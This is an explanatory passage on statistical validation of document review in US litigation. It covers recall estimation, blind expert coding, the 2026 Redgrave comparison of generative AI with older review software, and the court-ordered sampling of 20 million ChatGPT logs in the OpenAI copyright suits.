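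The requesting party received the recall estimate, a table of the expert's decisions on all 3,000 documents, and a copy of each non-privileged responsive document the review had missed. The two sides then discussed whether the review was substantially complete. If the samples suggested that the review had missed a substantial number of responsive documents that were more than marginal or duplicative, the producing party had to continue the review and repeat the check. Repeated checks can mislead, as with stopping rules, but here the other side would see the earlier results. Grossman decided any disagreement, and the parties could ask the court to review her decision.

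### A worked estimate

Suppose a party has used TAR on 1,000,000 documents, with these results:

| Pile | Documents | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Coded not responsive | 150,000 | 25 of 500 | 7,500 |
| Never read | 750,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 7,500 |

The party found about 90,000 responsive documents and missed about 15,000, so

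estimated recall = 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 7,500 + 7,500) = 90,000 ÷ 105,000, or about 86%.

Reviewers had read and rejected half of the missed documents. A party that trusted its reviewers and sampled only the unread documents would have counted all 100,000 as found and reported recall of 100,000 ÷ 107,500, or 93%. Separate samples also help the party decide what to fix. It should read further down the ranking if most of the missed documents are unread, and brief its reviewers again if they rejected most of them.

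Reviewers can easily be the weaker part of the process. In the 2026 test of generative AI that Cormack and Grossman analysed, the first-pass reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert called responsive. If those reviewers made the final decisions, recall by the expert's standard could not exceed 66%, no matter how good the software was.

The 86% recall estimate is also uncertain. Finding 20 responsive documents in a sample of 2,000 from the unread pile gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61% to 1.54% for the share of the pile that is responsive, or roughly 4,600 to 11,600 documents. That range alone puts recall between about 82% and 88%. Chance variation in the other samples widens the recall range by only a percentage point or two.

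A sample of 2,000 is less informative when more documents are left unread. Suppose the software had set aside 7.5 million documents and the sample contained two responsive ones. The estimate would still be 7,500 missed documents and 86% recall, but the interval for recall would run from about 72% to 91%.

The *Validation Protocol Order* (2020), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in a later antitrust case, reused much of Grossman's text and added a target for the margin of error. The producing party had to sample enough of its non-responsive documents to estimate recall within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, up to 2,500 documents. In the example above, a sample of 2,500 would give a margin of about 3.7 points, and reaching 3 points would take about 3,900 documents. The Virginia court also combined the documents that reviewers had rejected with those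 the software had set aside, which makes it harder to tell what went wrong.

### Documents lost before the review

The Illinois protocol covers only the documents left after keyword searches and other filters, and requires the parties to treat that collection as adequate. If keyword searches had removed a fifth of the responsive documents before the review in the example, the party could still report 86% recall, but recall for the whole search would be about 69%.

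Grossman and Cormack later criticized recall figures that leave out documents removed by keywords as "at best, an extreme case of moving the goalposts". Their 2020 model protocol adds a sample of 1,600 documents from those the keywords excluded. This check is still coarse, because by their calculation up to 0.23% of the excluded documents could be responsive even if none in the sample are. For the 15.6 million documents that Biomet's keywords removed, that would be about 36,000.

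In the Broiler Chicken case, the parties dealt with this risk by negotiation. They had to exchange proposed search terms, and a requesting party could ask that a limited number of employees' email go to the software without a keyword filter. This gave the requesting party some protection, but no estimate of what the keywords had removed.

### Where 70% to 80% comes from

An appendix to the Illinois order describes a recall estimate "on the order of 70% to 80%" as consistent with an adequate review, provided that an expert has coded the sample blind. Under the order, a review with somewhat lower recall may still be adequate, and one with recall in or above this range may not be, because the decision also depends on how many documents the review missed and what they contain.

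This customary range reflects the usual disagreement between competent reviewers. Grossman and Cormack estimate that this disagreement limits even an excellent review to a recall of about 70% when someone else scores it. They complain that lawyers now treat this figure as a pass mark, which requesting parties use to set targets that may be unachievable and producing parties use to excuse incomplete work.

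A party could also reach 70% without doing a good review. Grossman and Cormack imagine one that correctly applies its own standard of relevance, then relabels 30% of the responsive documents as non-responsive. Its recall is 70% when measured against that standard, but at most 49% (70% of 70%) when measured by an independent reviewer. A reported 70% can therefore come from a party that did about as well as a careful human reader, or from one that left out almost a third of what it knew to be responsive.

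Other judges have generally avoided fixed targets. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites litigation against Uber in which the court required the parties to disclose recall and prevalence but declined to set a percentage for either. In a case about social media and adolescents, another court ordered each party to take "reasonable steps" to validate its review without saying what those steps were.

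### Why the expert must code blind

In the worked example, each responsive document in the unread sample represents 375 documents in the collection, so a few different decisions by the expert can change the estimate substantially. Suppose she sees the earlier coding and accepts half of the decisions she would otherwise have reversed. On average, she will confirm 475 of the 500 documents coded responsive, and find 12.5 missed documents among those the reviewers rejected and 10 among the unread ones. The review has found the same documents, but estimated recall rises from 86% to 93%, an error that a larger sample would not correct.

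A blind expert can still favour her client by reading the requests narrowly, but she cannot apply the narrow reading only to missed documents. If she rejects a fifth of the responsive documents in every pile, estimated recall stays at 86%. A narrow reading raises the estimate only if missed documents are borderline more often than found ones, which is probably true to some extent.

*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) argues that validation in lawsuits often lacks independence because the same coding decisions are used to train the software, decide when to stop the review and measure its success.

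The researchers proposed two ways to place blind judgments within a review, to compare its recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything. They illustrated both in litigation over an insurance company's accounting practices before its collapse. A fair comparison must allow for either method to achieve higher recall. Cormack and Grossman later cited the study as consistent with their finding that software can agree with an expert more closely than the people who trained it do.

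Blinding under the Illinois order did not guarantee full independence. The expert could be a lawyer who had worked on the original review and might remember some of the documents or share any mistaken view of the requests from that review. She also coded on behalf of the producing party. When she coded a sampled document as non-responsive, the requesting party received her decision but, unlike the plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore*, had no right under the protocol to see the document.

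Even this much disclosure was controversial. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) linked the attention the order received to the disclosure of validation samples and coding decisions. A neutral expert could recheck some of the documents coded non-responsive without showing them all to the other side, which would address much of the remaining problem.

### The dispute over Rule 26(g)

Lawyers had already been arguing for several years about whether they needed such statistics. Rule 26(g) requires a reasonable inquiry but doesn't mention recall or sampling. In a 2013 law review article, Karl Schieneman and Thomas Gricks argued that lawyers who used TAR should support their certification with statistical evidence, including recall. Grossman and Cormack replied in 2014 that recall was a poor basis for judging a particular production. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the review-software company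 Relativity, cite this exchange as part of a sparse literature on what counts as successful discovery.

Grossman and Cormack doubt the precision of such estimates, and they also think a single number at the end is the wrong test of a reasonable inquiry. In their 2021 article, they argue that a court should be able to reject an unreliable method before a party uses it, because by the time the results show the search failed, it may be too late to repeat it.

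Grossman and Cormack propose that judges consider the factors in the *Daubert* test for expert evidence. These include whether researchers have tested the method and published the results for peer review, its known error rate, the standards for using it, and its acceptance among scientists. They accept that the test itself probably does not govern a search for documents, as Peck had held, but they want judges to use the factors as guidance, without a full hearing every time.

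Their caution about hearings is well founded. In *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America* (2012), the judge held two days of evidentiary hearings and 11 other conferences with the parties about how to search, then essentially told them to work it out themselves.

Peck had also written in *Da Silva Moore* that the goal is for a search to achieve higher recall and precision than another method, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case (reproduced in Grossman and Cormack, *Selected Court Citations*). Recall of 80% in one production does not show whether another method would have reached 90% for the same money.

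But there are good reasons to require some statistical evidence from the case itself. Grossman and Cormack concede that calling a process "TAR" or "CAL" doesn't establish that anyone has followed a tested procedure. They also wrote in 2020 that researchers had properly vetted very few commercial products. A court that relied only on published results would often have none for the product in question, and even good results wouldn't show whether a particular party had used it properly. A blind sample can expose a serious failure, whether it comes from the product or from how the party used it.

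The order requires the sample that Schieneman and Gricks would want, but it also reflects Grossman's objection to treating recall as decisive. This seems a sensible compromise, because a party has to produce evidence about its search but cannot settle the dispute just by reporting 75% recall.

### The same test for people

Producing parties who used software could fairly complain that courts tested it more strictly than human review. Bauer explains that courts traditionally accepted a lawyer's judgment that a manual review was reasonable unless the requesting party showed a deficiency. When parties began to use TAR, judges wanted recall figures. Grossman and Cormack accuse vendors and commentators of suggesting that TAR needs validation but keyword searches and manual review do not.

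The Illinois order applied to manual review as well as technology-assisted review. Even if people read everything, the party still needed an expert to code 3,000 documents blind. Bauer described this requirement for manual review as unique. If people had read all million documents in the example, marked 100,000 as responsive and missed the same 15,000, the sample would have led to the same estimate of 86%, with almost the same margin of error.

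She predicted that it would favour software in practice, partly because the manual reviewers' recall in Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison had varied so widely, from about 25% to 80%. But that comparison is weak evidence about the particular product a party buys. Bauer also argued that a failed manual review would be more expensive to repair, because people would have to reconsider their decisions one document at a time. Software can rank the documents again within hours after someone corrects its training examples. This does reduce the expense, though people may still have to read many of the documents in the new ranking.

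### What 80% recall can hide

Recall counts every responsive document equally, but a single email that describes an illegal agreement may matter more than thousands of routine sales reports. Suppose ten of the 15,000 missed documents in the example were decisive, half of them rejected by reviewers and half unread. The validation sample would have only about a 3% chance of containing any of the ten. The expert would probably find 45 missed documents of little importance, and both sides might reasonably conclude that the review had missed nothing that mattered. Even if 150 of the missed documents were important, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be only about 36%.

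Near-duplicate documents can also make a search look more complete than it is. The order had parties remove exact duplicates, but if a company circulated a report in forty slightly different versions, each version could count as a separate responsive document. A party that found all forty but missed one unusual email would have a recall of about 98% for those 41 documents.

Higher recall does not always make the important documents easier to find. In *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018), which Grossman and Cormack discuss, one defendant's production had 97% recall but only 17% precision. The plaintiffs received nearly all the responsive documents, but these made up only about 600,000 of the 3.5 million documents produced.

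The Illinois order partly addressed these problems by requiring the parties to consider, as part of the decision, whether the missed documents were new and important or merely repeated what the review had already found. Another order from the same court, in *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), likewise used a validation worksheet to estimate the number and importance of the documents found and missed. Reading the missed documents is better than counting them, but people can read only those in the sample.

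A targeted search can find important documents that a random sample misses. For keyword searches, the Illinois order let the requesting side propose additional terms once, up to 60 days after a court deadline for producing documents, and support them with examples from the documents it had received. If the plaintiffs found a private name for a suspicious arrangement in one executive's email, they could ask for a search for that name in other executives' email. An auditor who finds one serious incident in an agent's logs could similarly search the other logs for the commands and file names involved.

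## The Redgrave comparison of generative AI with older software (2026)

By 2026, some litigants were having a large language model check each document against a written description of what they were looking for, instead of training review software on coded examples. In June 2026, the American law firm Redgrave published a working paper that compared the language-model method with an older one on the same documents. It reported that generative AI had found 88% of the responsive documents, while a team of people using the older software had found 64%. In October, Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and concluded that the two methods had done about equally well.

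### Review by written instruction

Redgrave tested aiR for Review, a product of the software company Relativity. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains how it works, and a typical review goes roughly like this:

1. A lawyer writes a prompt, a plain-language description of what counts as responsive.
2. The lawyer runs the prompt on a sample that people have coded, looks at the disagreements and rewrites the prompt.
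3. The model reads the text of each document alongside the prompt. It returns a label, a short reason for the label and citations to the passages it relied on.
4. People check random samples of the labelled documents.

A lawyer can change the definition of responsiveness by editing a sentence of the prompt, whereas a trained classifier would need newly coded examples. The lawyer can also start without a responsive document, which would suit an auditor looking for behaviour that nobody has yet found in the logs. Testing the prompt still takes examples, and a mistake in the prompt affects every document, just as a mistake in the seed set does.

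ILTA, a legal technology association, notes in its guide for British litigants that the algorithms behind active learning are generally public and that academics have studied them. Outsiders know less about commercial language models. Emory, Pickens and Louis (2024), in *TAR 1 Reference Model*, nevertheless treat generative AI as one more algorithm that lawyers can use within an established TAR workflow. They think the usual sampling checks apply whether the labels come from a classifier or a language model.

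### The June study

Redgrave used 45,004 documents from the files of the drug maker Mallinckrodt, held in the Opioid Industry Documents Archive, a public collection at the University of California, San Francisco. A document was responsive only if it showed compliance with, violation of, or reckless disregard for federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, not if it merely discussed opioid sales.

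The working paper compares the generative review with a managed review, in which 24 contract lawyers coded documents in the order that Relativity's older active learning software suggested. The lawyers spent 1,123 hours over seven business days. The generative review took about 18 hours of attorney time, according to Robert Keeling, the paper's lead author, in *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's blog. Keeling is a co-managing partner of Redgrave and co-wrote the 2020 defence of human review.

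An expert then coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either result, and marked 73 as responsive. Against his decisions, the two reviews scored as follows:

| | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative tool | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) |
| Managed review | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

In the sample, these percentages mean that the generative tool found 64 responsive documents and the managed review found 47. The tool marked about 224 of the 1,000 documents as responsive, while the managed review marked about 120. Keeling acknowledges the tool's lower precision but argues that the extra reading is worth it in many high-stakes cases.

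Relativity makes both programs. It calls the study independent on its download page, *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, and advertises a 98% cut in review hours there. The review company Cimplifi hosted the documents and ran the managed review under Redgrave's supervision. Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) describes the company's role as neutral and says its reviewers did not know they were part of a study. This precaution was useful because reviewers who knew might have worked harder. But Cimplifi promotes AI-enabled review to its clients, so both companies had an interest in the result.

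### Filtered and unfiltered results

Cormack and Grossman object that the headline compared the results of two different tasks. In a filtered review, software selects documents, people read them, and the party produces only those they also judge responsive. In an unfiltered review, the party treats all of the software's selections as responsive. Redgrave reported a filtered result for the older software and an unfiltered one for the generative tool.

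The filter made a large difference because the contract lawyers and the expert understood the request differently. The older software had selected about 71 of the expert's 73 responsive documents, but the contract lawyers rejected about 24 of those. They also marked many documents that the expert did not, and he disagreed with 61% of the documents they called responsive. Cormack and Grossman compared recall on each task separately:

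| Who makes the final decision | Generative tool | Older software |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers (filtered) | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software (unfiltered) | 88% | 97.2% |

The generative tool lost its lead when the contract lawyers made the final decisions, because they would also have rejected many of the responsive documents it had found. The remaining gap of about five points amounts to three or four documents in the sample, too few to show that either tool was better.

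The unfiltered figures need more caution because the older software reached 97.2% recall by selecting 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, or 76% of the collection. Picking 76% of the documents at random would give an expected recall of 76%. The generative tool reached 88% recall while marking only about 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman concede that using the older software in this way would probably be disproportionate. Their better evidence is the trained software's gain curves, which pass within sampling error of the generative tool's results on both tasks.

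The generative tool could still have saved a lot of labour in a filtered review, where the contract lawyers would have read only the roughly 10,000 documents it marked. At their pace in the study, that would have taken 250 to 330 hours, depending on whether the 1,123 hours included the documents they coded later to complete the dataset. After counting the 18 attorney hours, the saving would have been about 70% to 75%, less than the advertised 98%.

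The managed review's own quality check also missed the contract lawyers' mistakes. *Gen AI TAR*, Cameron's critique for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, reports that the standard sample of discarded documents had put recall at 100%. The sample covered only documents that the software had set aside, hardly any of which were responsive. It left out the documents that people had read and rejected, some of them wrongly. The Broiler Chicken order requires a separate sample of such documents, so its procedure would probably have exposed the problem.

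### S-CAL and the limits of both analyses

Cormack and Grossman also ran S-CAL, their method for training on a fixed number of coded documents. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, none from the expert's sample, and repeated this 20 times. On average, S-CAL roughly matched the generative tool. Including documents further down S-CAL's ranking could also raise recall above 90%, which was not possible with the labels the generative tool had given. Converting the documents to numbers took less than an hour, and training and running S-CAL then took eight seconds.

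S-CAL would still take more human time. At the contract lawyers' pace, coding 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for the generative review. Contract lawyers may cost less per hour than the attorney who wrote the prompts, and the generative tool also has a fee, but Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman how much it would charge for use beyond a subscription's allowance. Most customers seem to expect generative AI to cost less than human review. In the *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both put generative AI in a lower per-document price band than attorney review.

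S-CAL agreed with the expert somewhat more than the contract lawyers who had trained it did, with an overlap of 0.361 against their 0.322. Random slips by individual reviewers may partly cancel out when software learns from many of them. The generative tool had the highest overlap, 0.421, when Cormack and Grossman counted only documents it had labelled "responsive" or "highly responsive". To reach 88% recall, Redgrave had also counted those labelled "marginal" or "error", which reduced the overlap to 0.275, the lowest of the four figures. A user has only these two practical cutoffs, and Cormack and Grossman see no principled way to choose between them.

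They have an obvious stake in the outcome because they invented CAL and S-CAL. They also ran both on a dataset for which the expert's answers already existed, but their baseline software is public and dates from 2015 and 2016, which leaves less room for tuning it to this test. Redgrave gave them the data and helped them understand it, but has kept its prompts and how it developed them confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the generative half of the comparison.

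Both sides accept that the study covers one matter. Keeling says it should not be used as a universal benchmark. Cameron notes that Redgrave also told readers the 64% reflected this particular team and set-up. Cormack and Grossman add that the 45,004 documents were a small, non-random part of 1.4 million, and that the results may be a poor guide to less famous disputes because opioid lawsuits were so widely publicized. A language model's training data may have included a good deal about the opioid industry, but it would include nothing about most companies' private disputes.

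Keeling attributes the low precision partly to the scarcity of responsive documents, which made up 7.3% of the sample although Redgrave had aimed for 20% to 25%. Cormack and Grossman found no evidence in the paper for the claim that precision would have been better in a richer collection. They point out that, if that claim is true, the tools would do worse on a full collection with a smaller share of responsive documents. All else being equal, Keeling is right, because the same false-alarm rate produces more false alarms when there are more non-responsive documents. The tool wrongly marked about 160 of the 927 non-responsive documents in the sample, or 17%. At that rate, an auditor searching 1.3 million agent logs for rare misconduct would have to read about 224,000 false alarms. A simpler question or a stricter cutoff should reduce that number, but the auditor would have to test by how much.

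### Courts and review protocols

In January 2026, Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* reported that no authority had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide responsiveness. The first relevant federal ruling came on 30 June, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust suit by subscribers in California. LinkedIn planned to use 25 search strings to cut its collection to 204,444 documents, then let aiR make the final decisions on responsiveness. People would check samples from each category of results.

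The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to forbid the search strings and to make LinkedIn run aiR on the complete files of 19 employees. They also wanted elusion estimates, error rates and the number of people checking the results. Beeler refused all three requests. The files of two of the employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and the plaintiffs had not shown that any search string was too narrow. She did order the parties to discuss the strings. On the statistics, she held that aiR was a form of TAR and that an earlier order required LinkedIn only to disclose that it was using TAR. She wrote that "mere speculation" about a deficiency did not justify an inquiry into LinkedIn's methods, as quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026).

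Andrew Peck, the judge who decided *Da Silva Moore*, now works at the law firm DLA Piper. The firm's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls *Schulte* the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final responsiveness decisions. It also says the plaintiffs had not challenged that part of the plan and Beeler had not questioned it. Because nobody argued the point, "accept" slightly overstates the ruling, which also does not bind other courts.

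Under *Schulte*, requesting parties must still prove that documents are missing before they can see the statistics. The Redgrave study suggests that even LinkedIn's elusion estimates would not have been enough, because a check of the discarded documents can look excellent even when recall is 64%. The plaintiffs would have needed estimates that covered the whole process, including the search strings.

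A week later, the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case in the same federal district, obtained an order requiring much more disclosure. Authors were suing the chip maker Cerebras over the books used to train its language models. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists the terms for a party that uses AI to review documents. The party must identify the model and its version, explain any earlier culling, disclose all its prompts, and mark up any change to them within three business days. It must also sample the documents the AI excluded, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the parties expect elusion of no more than 3%.

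Twigger, a discovery lawyer, adds in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that the party must report recall and precision, have people confirm every privilege decision and check for invented content. The party may withhold a truly proprietary prompt, but must let the other side's lawyers inspect it. Twigger said she would never have agreed to these terms. The federal rules did not require them, and she suspects the lawyers wanted to avoid a long series of motions about AI.

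A party could meet the 3% elusion limit in *Cerebras* after missing more than a third of the responsive documents. Redgrave's managed review missed about 26 of the 73 responsive documents, and these made up almost exactly 3% of the documents it left out. The other side would see the low recall figure, but under the protocol the parties must discuss corrective steps only if elusion is high.

Courts have not settled whether prompts must be disclosed when the parties have no such agreement. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, the historian Naomi Oreskes used AI to select documents for her expert report, and a magistrate judge in Connecticut held that the defendants could see her prompts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Experts AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that he treated the prompts as part of her method as an expert witness. That reasoning doesn't readily extend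 to lawyers reviewing their own client's documents. According to Twigger's *When Expert AI Prompts Become Evidence*, the ruling was also on hold while the district judge considered an objection.

The English position is similar but relies more on human checking. In *AI-Assisted Disclosure*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, Berger knew of only one judgment on the subject, *Gormsen v. Meta* (2025). The Competition Appeal Tribunal permitted AI review in that case but did not require it. The tribunal did not consider the technology experimental when it supplemented human review under stringent checks. In Australia, *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026) still recommended continuous active learning (CAL) when a party needed approval from a court or regulator, because generative AI lacked comparable precedent.

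Professional guidance mostly concerns validation. Law Gazette advises English litigants to plan sampling and quality control from the first day and to keep lawyers in charge of the prompts. Jeremy Pickens, a co-author of the 2024 article that fitted generative AI into the TAR workflow, took part in an August 2026 panel on a study comparing generative AI with CAL. Elevate (2026) reports his argument that sampling and validation matter more to a defensible result than the choice of technology. The Redgrave data support him, since recall depended more on who made the final decision than on which program had selected the documents.

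### Whether the model's reasons help

A classifier gives a reviewer only a score, while a language model also gives a reason. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, argues that this makes mistakes easier to fix. If the model labels a sales report responsive because it mentions a regulated drug, a lawyer can see from the reason that the prompt is too broad and rewrite it. Even a false reason may be useful if it leads the lawyer to test a better prompt on coded documents.

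A tool's reasons are riskier when people use them to decide whether a label is correct. After the blind coding, Redgrave's expert looked again at 151 documents he had called non-responsive and the tool had called responsive. This time he could see the tool's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive, and Cameron reports that he moved six more to borderline. Keeling presents the ten as documents the AI helped an expert find.

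Cameron objects that the expert may have been persuaded rather than corrected, and that nobody with more authority decided which had happened. The expert stood by most of his decisions, so he wasn't simply deferring to the tool. But Redgrave showed him only documents the tool had marked responsive and he had not. It did not show him the tool's reasons for rejecting documents he had called responsive, which might also have changed his mind.

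A one-sided second look can only raise the tool's score. If the ten changed decisions counted, the tool would have found 74 of 83 responsive documents, raising its recall from 88% to 89%. The managed review's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found. Redgrave rightly kept the blind decisions for its main result. Cameron proposes a better experiment that shows reasons in both directions and has an independent expert judge whether each change was a correction.

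Some lawyers make little use of these explanations. Mondaq's *Generative AI For Privilege Review* describes using a related Relativity product to look for privileged documents in an antitrust case. It describes relying on the product's categories to decide what people should check first, but not much on its reasons. Cameron also cites Grossman's warning that a citation shows that the model looked at the right document, but not that it understood the document correctly. He adds that Redgrave tested only yes-or-no labels, so its results don't show that the same products' summaries and chronologies are reliable.

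Citations are most useful for checking positive labels. If a model labels a log as showing that an agent used a password without permission, and cites the command, an auditor can go to that line and read what came before it. No single passage can prove that a log contains no such act, so the auditor would have to read the whole log to be sure of a negative label. Any acts the model missed are in the logs it labeled negative, so someone who has not yet seen the model's reasons still needs to code a random sample of those logs.

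## The ChatGPT logs in the OpenAI copyright litigation

The parties in the copyright suits against OpenAI had to search text written by a language model, whereas the Redgrave study used a language model to search documents written by people. The parties disagreed over whether OpenAI should hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations or only those it found through its own search. Two federal judges in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample.

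The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train ChatGPT. The publishers said ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles word for word. Their suits became part of a consolidated action of 16 lawsuits, some by book authors, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026).

### The size of the sample

In May 2024 the publishers asked for chat logs "related to" their content. OpenAI replied that it could not readily search for them. In a brief filed on 10 December 2025, OpenAI (2025) explained that it compresses conversations for long-term storage, so only a few details, such as the date, remain searchable. To find every mention of the Times, it would have had to decompress billions of conversations. The two sides therefore agreed to use a sample and spent months negotiating its size.

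The publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their works. The table applies those rates to each sample size the parties proposed. The last column gives the 95% margin of error at the lower rate, as a percentage of the estimated number of related conversations.

| Proposed sample | Proposed by | Related conversations expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
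| 1.4 billion | Publishers, May 2025 | 14,000 to 84,000 | ±2% |
| 20 million | OpenAI, June 2025 | 200 to 1,200 | ±14% |
| 120 million | Publishers, July 2025 | 1,200 to 7,200 | ±6% |

The publishers accepted 20 million chat logs but said they would keep asking for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had called its offer "surely more than enough", and it probably was for estimating how often ChatGPT drew on the publishers' works overall. But the plaintiffs claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, so a few hundred related conversations could provide very little evidence about most individual articles.

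### How the parties drew it

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI publicly described the 20 million conversations as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. According to OpenAI's brief, the publishers chose nearly 20 million conversations from a list of metadata that OpenAI had supplied. Both descriptions can be true if the publishers chose at random. They could hardly have chosen conversations for their content, because the content was still compressed.

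The sample leaves out temporary and deleted chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and conversations by business, education and API customers (developers who connect their own software to the model), according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). So a rate calculated from the sample applies only to the consumer conversations that OpenAI kept.

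Reports differ on what share of the stored logs this was. National Law Review gives 0.5% but also says that OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs, and 20 million is 0.5% of only 4 billion. The sample would be 0.1% of 20 billion logs, or 0.04% of 50 billion. The judges also used "tens of billions", so 0.5% is either a mistake or a share of some smaller group, such as the conversations on the metadata list. The discrepancy hardly affects the margins in the table, but it changes the totals. At a rate of 0.001%, 4 billion conversations would include 40,000 related ones, and 50 billion would include 500,000.

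### OpenAI's proposal to search the sample

By October 2025 OpenAI had spent more than two months decompressing the sample and removing users' identifying details. When the publishers asked for the whole sample, OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers accused OpenAI of breaking an agreement. OpenAI said the two sides had agreed on which conversations to search but had never discussed which ones it would produce.

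OpenAI proposed three techniques. Search terms would find conversations that mentioned a publisher or a work. N-gram matching would find conversations that shared a run of words with a work, such as 20 consecutive words from a Times article. Classifiers would sort the remaining conversations by type of use, and the publishers would see the statistics but not the text.

Several facts favoured the proposal. The publishers had requested only logs related to their content, and they estimated that more than 99.99% of the sample was unrelated to it. They had already accepted classifier data about ChatGPT and used n-gram searches on OpenAI's training data. In May 2025 the magistrate judge had told the parties to use classifiers on the API logs to protect privacy. In *Nichols v. Noom* (2021), another judge of the same court had ordered the use of search terms on users' chats with a weight-loss coaching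 service because so much of the material was personal and irrelevant.

The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy. OpenAI (2025) answered, in its first objection to the order, filed on 24 November, that litigants routinely exchange search terms and that these parties had already done so for other documents. OpenAI was right, but it did not address what the search might miss.

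### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in her *Order* of 7 November 2025, directed OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She thought it made no difference whether the parties had agreed to this. OpenAI had not shown why its removal of identifying details and the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties may do with each other's documents, were insufficient to protect users. She also pointed to *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, in which a California court had ordered a party to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI had used the sampling formula from that case, given in the first section, to argue for a smaller sample.

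OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, and that those records were single prompts with their answers, which reveal less than whole conversations. On 3 December Wang refused to change her ruling and explained it more fully. She found that conversations reproducing the publishers' works were relevant to their claims, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. A court deciding on fair use considers, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original, so it may need to know what people ordinarily use ChatGPT for. Wang considered the burden on OpenAI and its users minimal, and by then OpenAI had done much of the preparation.

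District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed Magistrate Judge Wang's rulings on 5 January 2026. Like Carter in *Da Silva Moore*, he asked only whether the magistrate judge had clearly erred or misapplied the law. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, quotes his finding that Wang did not have to explain why she rejected the search-term proposal, because she had adequately explained why she ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Stein also found that OpenAI had cited no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

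OpenAI had quoted Rule 26, which requires courts to limit discovery that a party can obtain by less burdensome means. But the rule helps OpenAI only if search results would have given the publishers the same information. Once Wang had found the unrelated conversations relevant to fair use, search results that left them out were no longer equivalent. OpenAI's best answer was that classifiers could describe those conversations without revealing them. Neither judge seems to have addressed this argument in any detail, which is a weakness in both rulings.

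### What a full sample makes possible

The publishers' experts wanted to study how ChatGPT used news content and how often it attributed false statements to the publishers. N-gram matching suits only part of this work. It can miss a close paraphrase that shares no long run of words with an article, even though someone who read the paraphrase might not need the original. The STAIRS searches similarly missed documents that described an accident without using the word "accident".

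With only the search results, the publishers could have calculated a minimum rate of copying by dividing the number of conversations found by 20 million, but they could not have estimated how many the search had missed. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, says the choice matters because when one side controls the search tools, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete or test different hypotheses. Stein's own reasons concerned relevance and privacy.

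Even with the full sample, checking a search by reading random conversations would be impractical. Suppose 1,200 conversations are related to the publishers' works and a search finds 600. The other 600 are scattered among nearly 20 million, so a reader would have to read about 33,000 random conversations, on average, to find one.

The experts can instead compare different searches. Suppose n-gram matching finds 600 related conversations, a language model looking for paraphrases finds 400, and 300 of these are the same. The first search has found 300 of the second search's 400, which suggests a recall of 75% and a total of

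600 × 400 ÷ 300 = 800 related conversations.

This calculation assumes that the two searches succeed or fail independently. But both will probably find the obvious examples and miss the obscure ones, so the true total is likely to be higher than 800. The experts can still read the 100 conversations that only the second search found, learn why the first missed them and search again. The same method would suit an auditor of agent logs, because misconduct may be just as rare and worded in as many ways.

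Wang's November order sets no recall target and requires no validation sample, and accounts of the later rulings mention neither. The order also leaves the choice of analysis to the publishers' experts. This arrangement is reasonable when the requesting party does the searching, since the publishers lose out if their own search is poor. If OpenAI had searched on the publishers' behalf, they would have needed something like the Broiler Chicken procedure, and its samples of a few thousand documents would have been far too small for a rate of 0.006%.

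### Privacy

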